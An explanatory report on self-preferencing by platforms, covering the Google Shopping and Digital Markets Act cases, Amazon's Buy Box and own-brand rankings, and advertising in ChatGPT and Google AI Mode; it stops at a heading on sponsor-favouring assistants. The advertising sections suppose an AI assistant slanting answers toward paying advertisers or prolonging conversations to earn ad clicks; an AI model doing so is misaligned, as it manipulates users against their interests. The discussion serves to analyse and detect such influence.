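A company that runs a search engine or an online shop can use its ranking to promote its own products, even if no advertiser pays it to. *Self-preferencing* means that a platform ranks its own products or services above rivals' for reasons other than merit. Regulators have spent years investigating it at Google, which runs a price-comparison service alongside its search engine, and at Amazon, which sells goods on the same site where it charges other businesses to sell theirs. The main difficulty is establishing that the ranking was not based on merit, because a company that puts its own product first will usually say that it was the best one.

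### How Google demoted comparison sites

A comparison-shopping site collects offers from many online shops and earns money when visitors click on them. Most of these sites depend heavily on search engines for visitors. Google entered the business in Europe in 2004 with Froogle, which did badly. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) quotes an internal Google document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work".

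From 2008, starting in Germany and the United Kingdom, Google treated its own comparison-shopping service differently from rival services. It ranked rival sites with its ordinary search algorithms, to which it added criteria that pushed comparison sites down. One example was Panda, a 2011 update aimed at pages with little original content. Comparison sites consist largely of descriptions and prices supplied by shops, so Panda sharply lowered their rankings. Google's own service had similar content, but Google exempted it from these algorithms and displayed its offers in a box at or near the top of the results page, with pictures and prices.

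The Commission objected to the combination of two practices. Google held rivals to a standard that it did not apply to itself, and it gave itself a display that rivals could not have. Google could defend some of this, since pictures and prices are useful and a person looking for a kettle may not want to click through to another page of links.

The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries and found that the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four of the results. On a desktop computer, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top one received about 35%. The first result on page two received about 1%. People might click on the top result because it is the most relevant, so the Commission also looked at what happens when a result moves. Moving the first result down to third place cut its clicks by about half.

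The Commission also compared how many people visited each service.

| Country | Growth in traffic to Google's service | Sudden falls at certain rival sites |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45-fold | 85% |
| Germany | 35-fold | up to 92% |
| France | 19-fold | 80% |

The growth figures look so large partly because Google's service had few visitors at first. The falls in traffic are better evidence, although they describe particular sites, some of which later partly recovered. Google argued that shoppers had moved to Amazon and eBay. That could explain some of the long-term decline, but a gradual change in habits would not make a site suddenly lose most of its visitors, and the Commission found no other factor that explained the drops.

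In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave the company 90 days to stop favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. Google had to use the same methods to position and display rival services as it used for its own.

### Different answers in Europe and the United States

Google appealed, and in November 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine and most of the decision. The court reasoned that people value a general search engine because it is open to results from anywhere, so it is abnormal for one to favour its own results. But it rejected the Commission's claim that Google had also harmed competition among general search engines.

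The EU's highest court dismissed a further appeal in September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* explains that the court allows a dominant company to favour its own services as "a general rule", but found that Google's conduct was discriminatory and fell outside fair competition. The court relied on the market conditions that comparison sites needed visitors from Google, that searchers rarely looked beyond the first few results, and that no other source could replace the visitors the sites lost.

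Google wanted the court to apply the stricter test that European law uses when a company refuses to share something it owns. The Commission would then have had to show that rivals could not do business without a place in Google's box. The court declined because Google had already let comparison sites into its search results, and the case was about the worse conditions it gave them there.

In the United States, the FTC had investigated much the same conduct and closed its inquiry in January 2013 by a unanimous vote. It accepted that Google's changes had hurt some rivals, and that some evidence suggested Google wanted to hurt them. But it concluded that Google had mainly been trying to improve its results. Other search engines had made similar changes, which suggested that the changes were useful in their own right. In a 2012 internal memo, which the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2015, the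 agency's staff had also advised against suing over this conduct. They thought that earlier American rulings were unfavourable and that Google had strong justifications.

The two agencies therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether improving the page justified putting rivals at a disadvantage. The FTC considered a design that improved the page legitimate even if rivals lost visitors as a result. The European Commission thought Google could have shown shoppers a useful box while applying the same rules to everyone who wanted to appear in it.

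### The auction and the claims for damages

In September 2017 Google responded to the Commission's order by turning its comparison service into a separate unit and letting rivals bid against it for places in the box. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes how the system works now. Only comparison services can bid. To appear, a shop must give its product list to one of them and pay it, and the service decides which of the shop's offers to bid on. Google charges the service when someone clicks.

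Rival services complained that the auction made them pay for visitors they should have received on merit. Suppose that a click is worth 40 cents to a rival and 30 cents to Google Shopping, that their advertisements are equally good, and that the winner pays the next-highest bid. If Google Shopping bids 30 cents, the rival wins and pays Google three-quarters of the click's value. If Google Shopping bids 38 cents, the rival still wins but keeps only 2 cents. Google Shopping would lose money if it won at a price above 30 cents, but the payment would go to its own parent company. Google said the unit had to cover its bids from its own revenue. That guards against bids above what a click is worth to Google Shopping, but the rival would still have to pay Google 30 cents for the click.

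A comparison service may also get no visitors from a place in the box, because nearly all the advertisements there link directly to a shop. According to the Commission's findings, as PPC Land reports them, advertisements that link to a comparison site fill an insignificant fraction of the places. The auction gave comparison services a role as advertising agents for shops, which is a different business from helping people compare prices.

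Some have since sued Google for compensation. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a German comparison site, and about €107 million to a smaller company, Producto. In July 2026 a Swedish court awarded PriceRunner, which is owned by the payments company Klarna, 14.3 billion kronor plus interest, or about €1.7 billion, according to Euronews' *Google ordered to pay Klarna €1.7 billion over search abuse* (2026). PriceRunner had asked for 77 billion kronor, but the presiding judge called the award undoubtedly the largest ever in a Swedish competition case, B.T.'s *Google skal betale milliarderstatning til svenske Pricerunner* (2026) reports.

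PPC Land reports that the Swedish court found the abuse had never stopped, which would mean the auction did not end it. According to Gräsberg's *Pricerunner* (2026), PriceRunner has appealed for more money, including compensation for harm after 2023, and argues that the award covers just 22% of its losses. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that other rivals were preparing claims by the end of July.

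### A rule that needs no proof of harm

Sixteen years passed between the start of Google's conduct in 2008 and the final judgment. The EU wrote the Digital Markets Act partly to avoid such delays. Article 6(5) forbids the largest platforms from treating their own services "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar services from other companies. It has applied to Google since 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened an investigation later that month.

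In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found on 23 July 2026 that Google had broken the rule and fined it €460 million. The case covers Google's comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, maps, translation, sports results and games, including a solitaire game that appears when someone searches for one.

As PPC Land explains, the Commission asked whether Google offers something distinct from its search engine on the results page, whether other companies offer something similar there, and whether Google gives its own version more prominence. Sports results counted as distinct because Google takes most of them from data it licenses from selected companies, rather than from a search of the whole web. Google replied that the law allows search results to take any form, including direct answers. The Commission agreed on that point but looked at what each feature lets people do,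 and a box where people can filter and compare hotel offers does the same job as a hotel-comparison site.

Google also argued that nobody had shown any harm to users or rivals. The Commission answered that it did not have to show harm, because the law applies whatever the effect on competition. The ban is therefore broader than the definition of self-preferencing at the start of this section, and Google can break it by giving its own service more prominence even when that service is better. The Commission also rejected any arrangement that requires rivals, without good reason, to become Google's business partners in order to receive equal prominence. It thought this turned them into suppliers to Google's own service, much as the shopping auction had.

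The fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, and the law allowed up to 10%. The order to change the page probably matters more. In *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a separate fine over Google's app store, the European Commission gave the company 60 days to comply and acknowledged that Google was already testing changes that made substantial progress. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that the law "continues to break everyday products", according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026).

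Google released a new European layout on 8 September. One specialised search engine, such as Booking.com, now appears at the top of the page for relevant searches, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a scrollable list of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants, without real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. According to Foo, in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, the company called this the largest reduction in quality in the search engine's history. It said tests with millions of Europeans had shown high dissatisfaction, with people retyping their searches to find what they wanted. It also said its earlier changes had reduced free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

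The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* points out that all these figures come from Google, which published neither the data nor the methods. Google also designed the page it was criticising, and it would benefit if Europeans blamed the law. Still, its complaint about hotels is plausible. A small hotel may have to pay commission to a booking site for a guest who would otherwise have found the hotel's own website. Article 6(5) protects companies that compete with Google's services, and treating a booking site fairly can leave the hotel or the person looking for a room worse off.

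When Google released the layout, the Commission had given no public verdict on it and was still discussing how to apply the ruling to the AI-generated answers in Google's search results.

### Amazon's Buy Box

Amazon has more ways than Google to profit from a ranking of products. It sells its own stock, some under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. It also charges other sellers a commission on each sale and fees for any storage, delivery or advertising they buy from it.

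Amazon often has several sellers for the same item, and it normally puts all their offers on one product page. The *Buy Box* is the default offer on that page, the one a shopper gets by pressing "Add to Cart" or "Buy Now". Shoppers have to open a separate list to see the other offers, and few do. The FTC says that nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box. An algorithm chooses the default offer based on factors such as price, delivery speed and the seller's record, which can save shoppers from having to compare many offers themselves.

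The algorithm can also benefit Amazon. Suppose one seller charges $20 for the kettle and delivers it in two days from its own warehouse. Another charges $21.50 and delivers just as fast, but pays Amazon to store and send it. The first offer is better for the shopper, but if the algorithm favours sellers who use Amazon's warehouses, it may choose the second. Amazon then earns the delivery fee as well as its commission.

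In December 2021 the Italian competition authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion for favouring sellers who used its delivery service. Only these sellers could get the label for Prime, Amazon's paid membership scheme. The label made their offers more visible and more likely to win the Buy Box. Amazon also exempted them from the strict performance targets it set for sellers who delivered goods themselves. The authority ordered Amazon to give the same benefits to any seller who met fair delivery standards. In 2025 an administrative court in Rome reduced the fine to about €752 million.

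The European Commission settled a related investigation in December 2022 without fining Amazon or finding that it had broken the law. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when it chooses the Buy Box winner, and to stop using private data about other sellers' businesses to compete with them. It also promised to show a second offer when one differs enough from the first in price or delivery. Sellers no longer have to use Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime. The promises about Prime and the second offer last seven years, and the rest last five.

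A second offer gives people a visible choice, though the first still benefits from being the default. If nearly everyone presses the first button they see, as the FTC's figure suggests, treating sellers equally probably matters more than showing a second offer.

### The American case against Amazon

In September 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in Seattle, alleging that it illegally maintains monopolies in the markets for large online shops and for services to sellers. The FTC says that Amazon searches the web for lower prices and removes sellers from the Buy Box if they charge less elsewhere. If so, a seller that pays lower fees on another site cannot pass the saving on to customers there without losing most of its Amazon sales. Amazon replies that it is right not to feature uncompetitive prices, and that the changes the FTC wants would raise prices.

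Other allegations concern *sponsored listings*, which are placements in Amazon's search results that sellers buy by auction. They look much like the results around them, apart from a small label. The FTC alleges that Amazon filled its results with advertisements that made products harder to find. It also alleges that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more advertisements that the company classed as defects, meaning that they were irrelevant to the search. In one example from the complaint, a search for water bottles produced an advertisement for deer urine, which hunters use as a lure.

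Paid listings can also push a popular product down the page, so its seller may have to buy a listing to regain its position. The FTC alleges that sellers pass these advertising costs on to shoppers, and that Amazon favours its own products in search results over ones it knows are better.

None of this has yet been proved at trial. In autumn 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed some claims under state law but allowed the main case to continue. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that a trial without a jury is due to start on 29 March 2027, but that date may still change. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, the two sides were arguing in October 2026 over whether to keep a late March start, because a Californian judge had called the January date for another trial against Amazon unrealistic.

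The FTC and 22 states brought a separate case on 31 August 2026. They allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set advertising prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon (2026) denies this and says that the average inflation-adjusted price of a click on its sponsored search listings stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, and that the share of clicks leading to a purchase grew by 24% between 2021 and 2025. If correct, those figures would show that advertisers got more for their money, but not what they would have paid if the auction had worked as they thought it did, which is what the overcharging claim depends on.

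### Amazon's own brands in search results

The best-known outside test of Amazon's search results came from The Markup, a non-profit news organisation. *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (Jeffries and Yin, 2021) examined 3,492 popular searches, leaving out the parts of the page that contain only advertising. Amazon's own brands and products sold exclusively on Amazon made up about 6% of the products in the sample but took about 20% of the first places.

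Jeffries and Yin also trained a model to predict which products Amazon would put first. Using only whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive, the model was right about seven times in ten. Star ratings and review counts were much less useful for prediction, and Amazon's products often came ahead of rivals with better ratings and more reviews. Many of the products placed first were labelled "Featured from our brands". Amazon told The Markup that it does not favour its own brands in search results and that these were "merchandising placements" rather than search results, though a shopper looking at a single grid of products is unlikely to see the difference.

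For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay studied people's everyday searches. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the products Amazon showed them, along with each product's position and characteristics. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar recorded characteristics. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the advantage from a sponsored listing.

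In October 2021, Reuters reported on internal documents from Amazon's business in India, in which employees described "search seeding", a technique for getting newly launched Amazon products into the first two or three search results. Amazon called Reuters' claims factually incorrect and unsubstantiated. The documents concern only new products in India, so they can't establish what Amazon does everywhere. New products also have no sales history and might need some help to be seen.

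### Telling favouritism from quality

Farronato and her colleagues compared products that looked alike in their data, but Amazon has data they did not. It knows how often customers return a product, complain about it or buy it again. If Amazon's brands do better on these measures, a ranking that simply puts good products first will place them above rivals with the same price and star rating. What a study like this measures is therefore a sum of two things:

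measured advantage = favouritism + difference in unobserved quality

Suppose a study finds Amazon's batteries ten places above similar ones. Amazon may have added a ten-place bonus, or there may be no bonus and the batteries may rank higher because they last longer. The study could also underestimate the bonus. If Amazon's batteries are worse in ways the researchers can't see, and deserve to rank five places lower, then the bonus must be fifteen places to produce the ten-place gap.

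Adding data to the comparison does not always help. A product that starts near the top of the page sells more and collects more reviews. If researchers then compare it only with products that have as many reviews, they may mistake the results of earlier favouritism for evidence of quality.

In *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (2023), Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel discuss another approach, which is to look at how products perform once people see them. Suppose that five of every 100 shoppers who see a rival's product in third place buy it, but only three of every 100 buy an Amazon product in the same position. That would suggest that Amazon holds its own products to a lower standard when ranking them. This approach requires sales data, and a purchase, like a click or a play, does not show whether the person was satisfied afterwards.

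Researchers can also compare rankings before and after a rule change. In *Amazon Self-Preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024), Waldfogel found that Amazon's brands ranked about 24 places better on average than other products with similar basic characteristics. Their advantage fell from about 30 places to about 20 around the time the EU named Amazon as a company covered by the Act in 2023, while other major brands' positions did not change. The quality of Amazon's products is unlikely to have dropped so much in a few months, so unobserved quality is a poor explanation for the fall. This suggests that at least some of the original advantage was favouritism, although Amazon could have changed its algorithm for other reasons at the same time. The remaining advantage of about 20 places could reflect either favouritism or unobserved quality.

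The FTC alleges that Amazon promotes its own products over ones it knows to be better. This allegation concerns data that outsiders lack but a court can order Amazon to hand over, so the trial may provide better evidence than any audit of search pages.

### What shoppers gain and lose

Customers can benefit when a shop favours its own brand. Supermarkets put their own cereals at eye level, and many people are glad to find them because they cost less. Suppose another company sells a frying pan on Amazon for $20 and pays a 15% commission, so Amazon earns $3. Amazon's own pan is just as good, costs it $11 to supply and sells for $16. If Amazon ranks its own pan first and the shopper buys it, the shopper saves $4 and Amazon earns $5 instead of $3.

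Now suppose that Amazon raises its price to $19 and switches to a thinner pan that still costs it $11 but is worth $3 less to the shopper. Someone who buys it instead of the rival's pan saves $1 but loses $3 in quality, and so is $2 worse off. Amazon now earns $8 on each sale, which gives it a stronger reason to put its own pan first. The same ranking served the shopper in the first case but only Amazon in the second, and an observer who saw only the order of the results could not tell the two cases apart.

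Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay tested how much people value Amazon's brands in a later field experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. They again used a browser extension, this time to hide Amazon's brands from randomly chosen participants. Those participants mostly bought other products that were similar in most of the ways the researchers could measure. The researchers found no sign that these participants searched more or moved to other retailers.

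On this evidence, Amazon's brands do shoppers no serious harm, but shoppers would not miss them much either. If the ranking steers a shopper towards an Amazon battery, the shopper probably loses little because the alternatives are so similar, while the company that makes the other battery loses the whole sale. This helps explain why most complaints about self-preferencing come from businesses, and why regulators have found it easier to show harm to rivals than to customers.

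The experiment could not show what would happen if Amazon's brands disappeared for all shoppers. Rival makers might raise their prices if they no longer had to compete with Amazon Basics. They might also invest more in new products if they stopped expecting Amazon to copy them and rank the copy first. In *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?* (2022), Andrei Hagiu, Tat-How Teh and Julian Wright model a ban on platforms selling their own products. In their model, the ban often leaves consumers worse off, because those products hold down other sellers' prices. Banning only the copying and the steering of shoppers towards the platform's products generally works better, if a regulator can detect them.

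## ChatGPT and Google AI Mode: advertising in AI assistants

A search page lists several results, so a person can skip the ads and compare the rest. An *AI assistant*, a conversational system built on a large language model, often gives a single recommendation, and someone who asks for a good mattress can't see which ones it left out. A place in that answer would be worth a great deal to a mattress company. OpenAI has shown ads in its assistant, ChatGPT, since February 2026. It says it does not sell places in the answer and puts the ads underneath. Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine.

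### How ads came to ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). The centre links his change of mind to internal documents projecting that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. By December 2025 OpenAI was discussing ads "within or alongside" its answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships*. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) mentions other reports from that month that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content.

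On 16 January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers and that it would always label ads and keep them separate from answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let people turn off personalisation, and always offer a paid plan without ads. The last principle in the document includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

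ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on 9 February to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads. A person looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. People on the Free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI said it would not show ads near subjects such as health and politics, or to anyone who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18.

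At first, ChatGPT advertisers paid for each thousand times an ad appeared. In May, OpenAI let them bid for clicks and opened a self-service tool for buying ads. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes both, along with software for tracking what people do after they click. By then, American advertisers could also reach people who had not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

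ChatGPT then got new ad formats. One is an upright ad that could allow three or four to appear side by side, according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows another, a larger picture ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. In September, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The agent presumably works for the business, although the person reached it through an assistant that is supposed to work for them.

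### How the system picks an ad

In October OpenAI explained how it chooses ads, and *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises the steps. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the conversation and proposes candidate ads. Filters check whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response, and whether the advertiser has budget left. An auction sets the placement and price. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, and a final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

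*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system can consider several messages together. Suppose someone asks about Santa Fe, then mentions a toddler, then says that hotels there look expensive. Together, these messages suggest a need for a cheap family cottage, which none of them mentions. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation they want, but OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, warns that these hints are not exact keywords. The auction weights bids by relevance, much as Google's does, and the page suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

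The ad system's models and code are separate from those that write the answer. This makes OpenAI's promise more credible because, as EconoTimes describes it, information passes from the conversation to the ad system and nothing needs to pass back. The separation also has the ordinary engineering purpose of keeping a fault in the ad system from delaying the reply.

How well the matching works is less clear. In March OpenAI reported low dismissal rates and no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. People may fail to dismiss an ad because they haven't looked at it, and they can't report a slanted answer that they haven't noticed. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described ads that got clicks at a reasonable rate but ran into problems afterwards. OpenAI has called a click a possible sign that an ad was relevant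 and helped someone. YouTube once made the same kind of inference from views.

### How large the business is

By 31 August, ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year at their current rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that such figures scale up revenue from a short period to a full year, so a busy shopping season can inflate them.

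More than 100,000 advertisers had run ChatGPT campaigns by 21 October, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ads at 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave 83, but it also gave 63 for September, which makes 89 with the 26 new countries. To fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, OpenAI signed deals in November with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads across many websites, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

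ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year in advertising revenue comes to $2.50 per user, compared with the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays. Revenue per person who sees ads must be higher, because the average includes customers on ad-free plans and people in countries without ads. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so advertising is still a small part of its income, whereas Google and Facebook came to depend on it. John Battelle, a historian of Google, doubts that OpenAI's path will be quite the same as theirs, but thinks the company hopes to repeat their success (Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*).

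That small share probably makes the January promises easier to keep for now, but they will be harder to keep if the company's plans come to depend on rapid growth in ads.

### Google and the other assistants

Google put ads in AI Mode but has been more cautious with its Gemini app. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in Gemini. AI Mode was the easier place to start because people already expect ads in a search engine.

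In October 2026 Google extended ads in AI Mode to follow-up questions. Each follow-up uses computing power, but it now also gives Google another chance of an ad click, so long conversations are more valuable to the company than when only the first answer could carry ads.

Google has also said that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. Google therefore loses some revenue when people ask AI Mode a question instead of searching, and has a reason to add ads until AI Mode earns as much as search. It may still accept the loss if people would otherwise take their questions to ChatGPT.

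Microsoft has shown ads in its assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023, and by January 2026 both it and Google were earning billions from AI-powered ad placements, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026). In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a conversation can help sell something without containing any ads. Perplexity, an AI search company, started testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but was phasing out ads by early 2026 because it worried that they would make people doubt its answers.

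### What separate ads do to incentives

OpenAI argues that ads pay for wide access. Running ChatGPT is expensive, and most of its users would not or could not pay a monthly fee. The company says ads let it give those people better features and higher usage limits, that ChatGPT's answers stay independent, and that anyone who dislikes ads can buy a plan without them. This is a serious argument, because people who can't afford an ad-free assistant don't benefit from it.

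Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, has decided against ads of any kind. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, but one that earns money from ads would also consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers is meant to prevent this. But Anthropic also objects to ads that stay outside the answer, because they create a motive to increase how long and how often people use the assistant, even though the most useful conversation may be short.

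As a rough example, suppose that a reply costs one cent to produce, one person in 100 clicks an ad, and each click earns $4. An ad then earns four cents on average each time it appears, four times the cost of the reply.

| Conversation | Profit with an ad under every reply | Profit with no ads |
|---|---|---|
| One reply settles the question | 3 cents | −1 cent |
| The question takes five replies | 15 cents | −5 cents |

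A company that shows ads in its assistant makes more money when conversations run longer. Without ads, it spends less on a user with a free plan or a flat monthly fee if the first reply is enough. The incentive to prolong conversations is weaker in practice, because not every reply carries an ad and users can leave an assistant they find long-winded. An ad-free company also has an incentive to cut corners, since it saves money when subscribers get cheaper answers or use the service less, as long as they don't cancel.

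OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses half of Anthropic's objection. It does not cover how often people return, and a company can encourage daily visits without making them longer.

Anthropic also argues from history that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as companies build them into revenue targets and products. The history of search supports this, and ChatGPT's ads have spread to more people, places and formats within ten months. But that expansion doesn't break the January principles, and a successful new product would normally grow. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the contrast, since it competes with OpenAI to sell subscriptions and business contracts. It concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It has promised to be transparent about its reasons if it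 reconsiders, but has not promised to stay ad-free permanently.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the ads began. In a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", she accepted that AI is expensive and did not call advertising unethical. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior agenda, and that OpenAI could now profit from what they had revealed. She expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the advertising business would create strong incentives to override them. She recalled that Facebook had also made early promises about users' control of their data.

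Hitzig saw options beyond running ads or limiting assistants to the rich. She suggested that companies could use income from business customers to subsidise everyone else, that independent overseers could have binding power over the use of conversations in advertising, or that a trust or cooperative could control users' data. The first would remove the motive to sell ads if business customers paid enough. The other two would leave the motive in place but give somebody outside the company the power to restrict how it acted on that motive.

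### Why a limit on ads can weaken the free plan

A regulator worried about these incentives might limit how many ads an assistant can show. People would then see fewer ads, but the company could respond by making the free plan worse. A good free plan keeps people using the assistant, which creates more places for ads, but it also gives them less reason to pay for a subscription. With ads limited, the extra use would bring in less income to offset the lost subscriptions.

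Suppose a company can give 1,000 free users either a weak model or a strong one. It earns three cents for each ad it shows. The figures are invented and cover one month.

| Free plan | Running cost | Income from upgrades | Replies suitable for an ad | Profit with ads on all of them | Profit with ads on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $200 | $150 | 10,000 | $250 | $100 |
| Strong model | $400 | $100 | 20,000 | $300 | $0 |

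With no limit on ads, the company chooses the strong model, because the extra ads bring in $300 and the switch costs $250 ($200 in computing and $50 in lost upgrades). If a rule halves the number of ads, the extra ads bring in only $150, so the company goes back to the weak model. Free users then see a quarter as many ads but have a worse assistant.

The turning point is easy to find. If *a* is the share of suitable replies that carry an ad, the strong model is more profitable when

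*a* × 10,000 × $0.03 > $250

which means that *a* has to exceed about 0.83. A limit of 90% would spare people some ads without changing the model they get, and any limit below 83% would cost them the strong one. Whether they would be better off depends on how much the ads bother them and how much worse the weak model is. Someone who uses the assistant to settle arguments about films may prefer the weak model with fewer ads, while someone who relies on it for schoolwork may not.

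OpenAI already offers its free users a version of this trade by letting them turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages. A legal limit would make that choice for everyone. The example also assumes that the company can lower quality, but it may not be able to if its users would leave for a rival's good free plan.

### Rules for chatbot ads

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has proposed a bill on chatbot advertising to minors. The case for starting with children is fairly strong. Ofcom's test with Google results suggested that they are worse than adults at recognising ads, and they may confide in an assistant more readily than they would type the same thing into a search box. The economic objection is also weaker for minors, because OpenAI already chooses to forgo income from advertising to them. A law could stop the company from reversing that policy and could also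 cover its competitors.

Determining a user's age is the difficult part. According to its help page, OpenAI identifies minors from their account information and, where available, a prediction of their age. A logged-out user provides much less information, so a rule would have to specify how sure a company must be of that user's age before showing them an ad.

For adults, the FTC's guidance on disclosing search ads is an obvious model. ChatGPT's labelled ads seem to follow it, but labelling an ad below the answer doesn't protect users if payment has affected the answer itself.

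### What assistants have copied from search

AI assistants have quickly repeated search engines' early steps in selling ads. Google took about two years to go from charging advertisers each time an ad was shown to auctioning clicks, and OpenAI took three months.

| Step | Google search | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ads sold by the showing | 2000 | February 2026 |
| Ads sold by the click | 2002 | May 2026 |
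| More room for ads | Up to four text ads above the results from 2016 | Formats for larger ads and possibly several side by side, 2026 |
| Ads above the unpaid material | Yes | No, ads appear below the answer |
| Fainter labels | 2013 to 2019 | No evidence so far |
| Payment changes the unpaid material | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

OpenAI could copy methods that Google had to work out, so its speed is little evidence of how soon it will weaken its ad labels, if it ever does. Ads below ChatGPT's answers are also easier to ignore than Google's, which people have to scroll past. OpenAI's move to what it calls "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users deserves attention, because an advertiser's agent that talks like ChatGPT could be harder to tell apart from it than an ad box with a picture.

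### How payment in the answer would show

The most convincing outside evidence that ads influence ChatGPT's answers would be that it recommends a brand more often while the brand's maker is buying ads and less often when the maker stops. The self-service tool makes this fairly easy to test. A company could run its ads in randomly chosen weeks while researchers asked the same shopping questions every week and counted recommendations in the answers, excluding the ads. Choosing the weeks at random matters because companies usually advertise when they launch a product, and an assistant might then mention the product more often because of the news coverage.

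Suppose the assistant recommends the brand for 20% of 1,000 questions asked in weeks without ads, and researchers ask another 1,000 in weeks with ads. By the same calculation as for Netflix's A/B tests, the difference would have to exceed about 3.5 percentage points before the researchers could reasonably rule out chance. A rise to 26% would be strong evidence that payment had influenced the answers, but a rise to 21% would not. Even a clear null result for a small shoe company would not show how the assistant treats its largest advertisers.

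This test would miss a subtler kind of influence. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two versions of its answering model that users like equally well, but one more often ends its answers by suggesting something to buy. If OpenAI releases that version because it leads to more clicks on ads, advertising has changed the answers, even though the ad system and the answering model share no code and no brand has gained over another.

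Researchers could look for this by checking whether free users who see ads get more suggestions to buy things, or more invitations to continue the conversation, than free users who have opted out of ads. But if everyone gets the same model, both groups would get the same altered answers, so this comparison would not reveal the change. Outsiders would then need the company's records showing how it chose between versions, especially whether ad clicks, ad revenue or the number of commercial conversations counted in the decision. The 2019 emails between Google's search and ads teams became public only through an antitrust suit.

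## Experiments with AI assistants told to favour a sponsor

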